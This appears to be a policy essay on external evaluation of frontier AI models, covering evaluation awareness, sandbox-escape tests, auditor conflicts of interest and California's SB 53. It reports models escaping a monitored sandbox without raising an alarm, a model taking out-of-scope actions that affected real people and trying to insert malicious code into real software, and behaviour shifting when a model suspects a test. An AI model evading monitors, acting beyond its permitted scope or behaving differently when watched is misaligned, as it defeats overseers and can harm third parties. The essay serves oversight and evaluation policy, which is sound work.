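AISI's 96% and Anthropic's 43% do not conflict, because the tests used different scenarios and counted different things. AISI counted every case in which the model considered that it was being tested, while Anthropic counted only those in which this awareness appeared to affect a choice. AISI's result makes it much less likely that the model believed the other 57% of Anthropic's scenarios were real, which someone who read only the card might assume.

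In its other experiment, AISI tested ability by telling models to try to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitoring program watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. These attempts exclude runs it refused, which made up 64% of its runs across the experiment. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs there (0.36 × 0.45).

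AISI's 45% is compatible with Anthropic's 3.1% because the tests differed. AISI told the model to escape and tested a version without safeguards, whereas Anthropic's figure appears to show how often the model crossed a boundary without being told to. Together, the figures suggest that the model seldom breaks out but has become better at doing so undetected. An assessor who had only the card would have learned that breakouts were rare, but not that the model had become better at hiding them. AISI still considers monitoring useful, partly because the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

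### What the Mythos 5.2 tests leave open

The most important unanswered question is how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test. Suppose AISI had run 1,000 cases and seen no misbehaviour. With the model suspecting a test in 96% of them, only 40 would show how it acts otherwise. By the same calculation as for the 60 failed attempts, the true rate of misbehaviour when the model does not suspect a test could still be as high as 7.2%. That figure also assumes the 40 cases resemble real use, but they may just be the ones too short or simple to make the model suspicious.

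Awareness of being tested does not always make a model look safer. Järviniemi and colleagues examined why Mythos 5 had attacked real people during a test and found that it often reasoned, without good grounds, that those people were part of a simulation. Awareness may have made its conduct worse. They recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model wrote that the situation was fake. A model that makes this mistake in a test could also make it in real work.

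cheema's main objection to the Mythos 5.2 card is that it gives almost no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour, in either direction. Anthropic had named the general problem before. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe". Naming the limitation doesn't give readers a way to adjust the results for it.

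A tester with white-box access could try to measure how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. The tester would run the same scenarios twice, suppressing the internal signs of recognition the second time, and compare the rates of misbehaviour. The difference would give a rough estimate of the effect. Similar rates would be reassuring, provided that the suppression had worked and hadn't damaged the model in other ways.

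The 25 specialists interviewed for AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, who came from developers, governments, universities and charities, disagreed about whether honeypots, scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, provide meaningful evidence. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that some of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening faster than they had expected. A "low" rating for Mythos 5.2 is therefore a reasonable provisional judgement, but it should not carry over to the next model without new tests.

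### Shortages of secure facilities and staff

Outside testing can cause harm. The attack that Järviniemi and colleagues studied happened in July 2026, during UK AISI's cybersecurity tests of Mythos 5. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, its standard practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions outside the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the most serious case, the model tried to get malicious code into real software. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted, and has since tightened its security and monitoring.

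Anthropic's own four incidents had a different cause. A single outside partner had built all the tests, and a configuration error connected them to the internet, although Claude had been instructed that it had no connection. These incidents make it easier to understand why a developer would be reluctant to hand over a version without safeguards. They are a good reason to demand a secure test environment first, but not to refuse outside tests altogether, since developers' own tests have failed in the same way.

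Secure facilities are expensive, and the people who can use them have limited time. METR published summaries of four Anthropic models between June 9 and November 9. Reviewing each model for 20 business days would have taken 16 weeks in total, for just one developer. The EU's small safety unit and its American counterpart deal with many developers at once. Companies also need staff to set up access, answer questions and supervise visitors. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and using standard terms so that the two sides don't have to negotiate new ones each time.

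The experts also move between the bodies that write the rules, apply them and follow them. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, lists one of its writers as having since moved to Anthropic, another to the California office that receives developers' filings, and a member of its advisory group to OpenAI. These moves bring knowledge into government, but they also make it harder to find a qualified reviewer with no ties to the company under review.

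### Who pays the auditor and who edits the findings

METR worked on Mythos 5.2 without pay. It drafted the summary that appeared in Anthropic's system card, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. METR states these terms at the top of the summary, but readers can't see what Anthropic changed, if anything.

An unpaid evaluator still has a conflict of interest if it depends on a developer's goodwill for access to the next model, because it then has a reason to soften its criticism. For a paid auditor, the fee is a second conflict. Paid auditors will soon be more common, because the companies in the White House accord are due to hire outside auditors by the end of December, and each company will choose and pay its own.

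Financial auditors also have a conflict of interest, because the companies they audit pay them. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars audit firms from selling many other services to companies they audit and makes them change the lead partner every five years. Similar rules would help with AI, but it would help more if a regulator chose the auditor and paid it from a levy on developers. The auditor would then lose nothing by reporting bad news, as long as the developer also couldn't cut off its access.

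Readers can also easily credit an evaluator with more than it examined. In its summary for Opus 5.5, METR says that it did not set out to verify compliance with Anthropic's thresholds and did not assess the model's alignment. A reader who saw only that METR had evaluated the model might assume it had approved the model on both counts. In a section of the August *Risk Report*, Claude reviews Anthropic's risk assessment. Claude may well find gaps in the argument, but it can't independently check whether Claude models are safe.

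Restrictions on publishing can make a good finding hard to use. AISI's results include a model codenamed DERWENT, which escaped unnoticed in 32% of its attempts, but AISI did not disclose whose model it was. The figure helps researchers see that the trend isn't limited to one model. However, customers can't use the figure to avoid DERWENT, and a regulator would have to ask AISI for the model's name.

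Some restrictions are necessary because a full transcript could describe a pathogen or a way past a safeguard. A fair agreement would let the developer request the removal of such details, require the evaluator to mark each removal, and leave the final decision on the conclusions to the evaluator. Publishing separate reports can also protect a finding. AISI and Anthropic each analysed the July incident and both published on October 23, so readers can compare their accounts.

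### The "trust but verify" argument

California's 2025 report on frontier AI policy proposed an approach called "trust but verify", and SB 53 puts part of it into law. *Trust but Verify* argues that lawmakers may lock in bad rules if they act too early, or leave the public exposed to serious harm if they wait for proof. Companies also hold most of the technical knowledge. The state should therefore trust them to design their own safety practices but require them to disclose the evidence, which public bodies would check. Lawmakers can then use that evidence to write better rules.

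The obvious objection to SB 53 is that it relies much more on trust than on verification. The law doesn't require large developers to use outside evaluators, and it gives the state no routine way to test the models or inspect the records behind the risk summaries it receives. If Mythos 5.2 had undergone only the checks SB 53 requires, nobody would have published AISI's 96% or 45% figures.

SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that lies in a reassuring report risks a fine if someone discovers the falsehood. The law excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith. That exception is fair, but it means the threat of a fine would do little to uncover an honest error, such as a faulty search for incidents.

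The law also bars retaliation against employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents and report a serious danger, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous reporting channel inside the company. Whistleblowing is probably the best way to verify disclosures when a company conceals its decisions. However, it can't reveal a problem that no employee has noticed, and staff in other jobs don't get the same protection.

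A more persuasive defence is that compulsory audits would have been premature. There are few qualified evaluators and no settled standard for their work, so a universal requirement might have produced a lot of paperwork and little scrutiny. *Trust but Verify* calls the law a first step and accepts that California must strengthen its evaluation system and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

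The shortage of evaluators is a good argument against checking everything, but not against checking a sample. Suppose a developer's report makes 100 checkable claims, of which five are false, and an auditor checks 20 at random. The chance of finding at least one false claim is:

1 − (80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76) ÷ (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 68%

Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit that repeats a sample of a developer's tests would cost $1 million or more. For a company just above SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The 68% figure assumes that the auditor chooses the sample, because a developer that knew which five claims were false could leave them all out.
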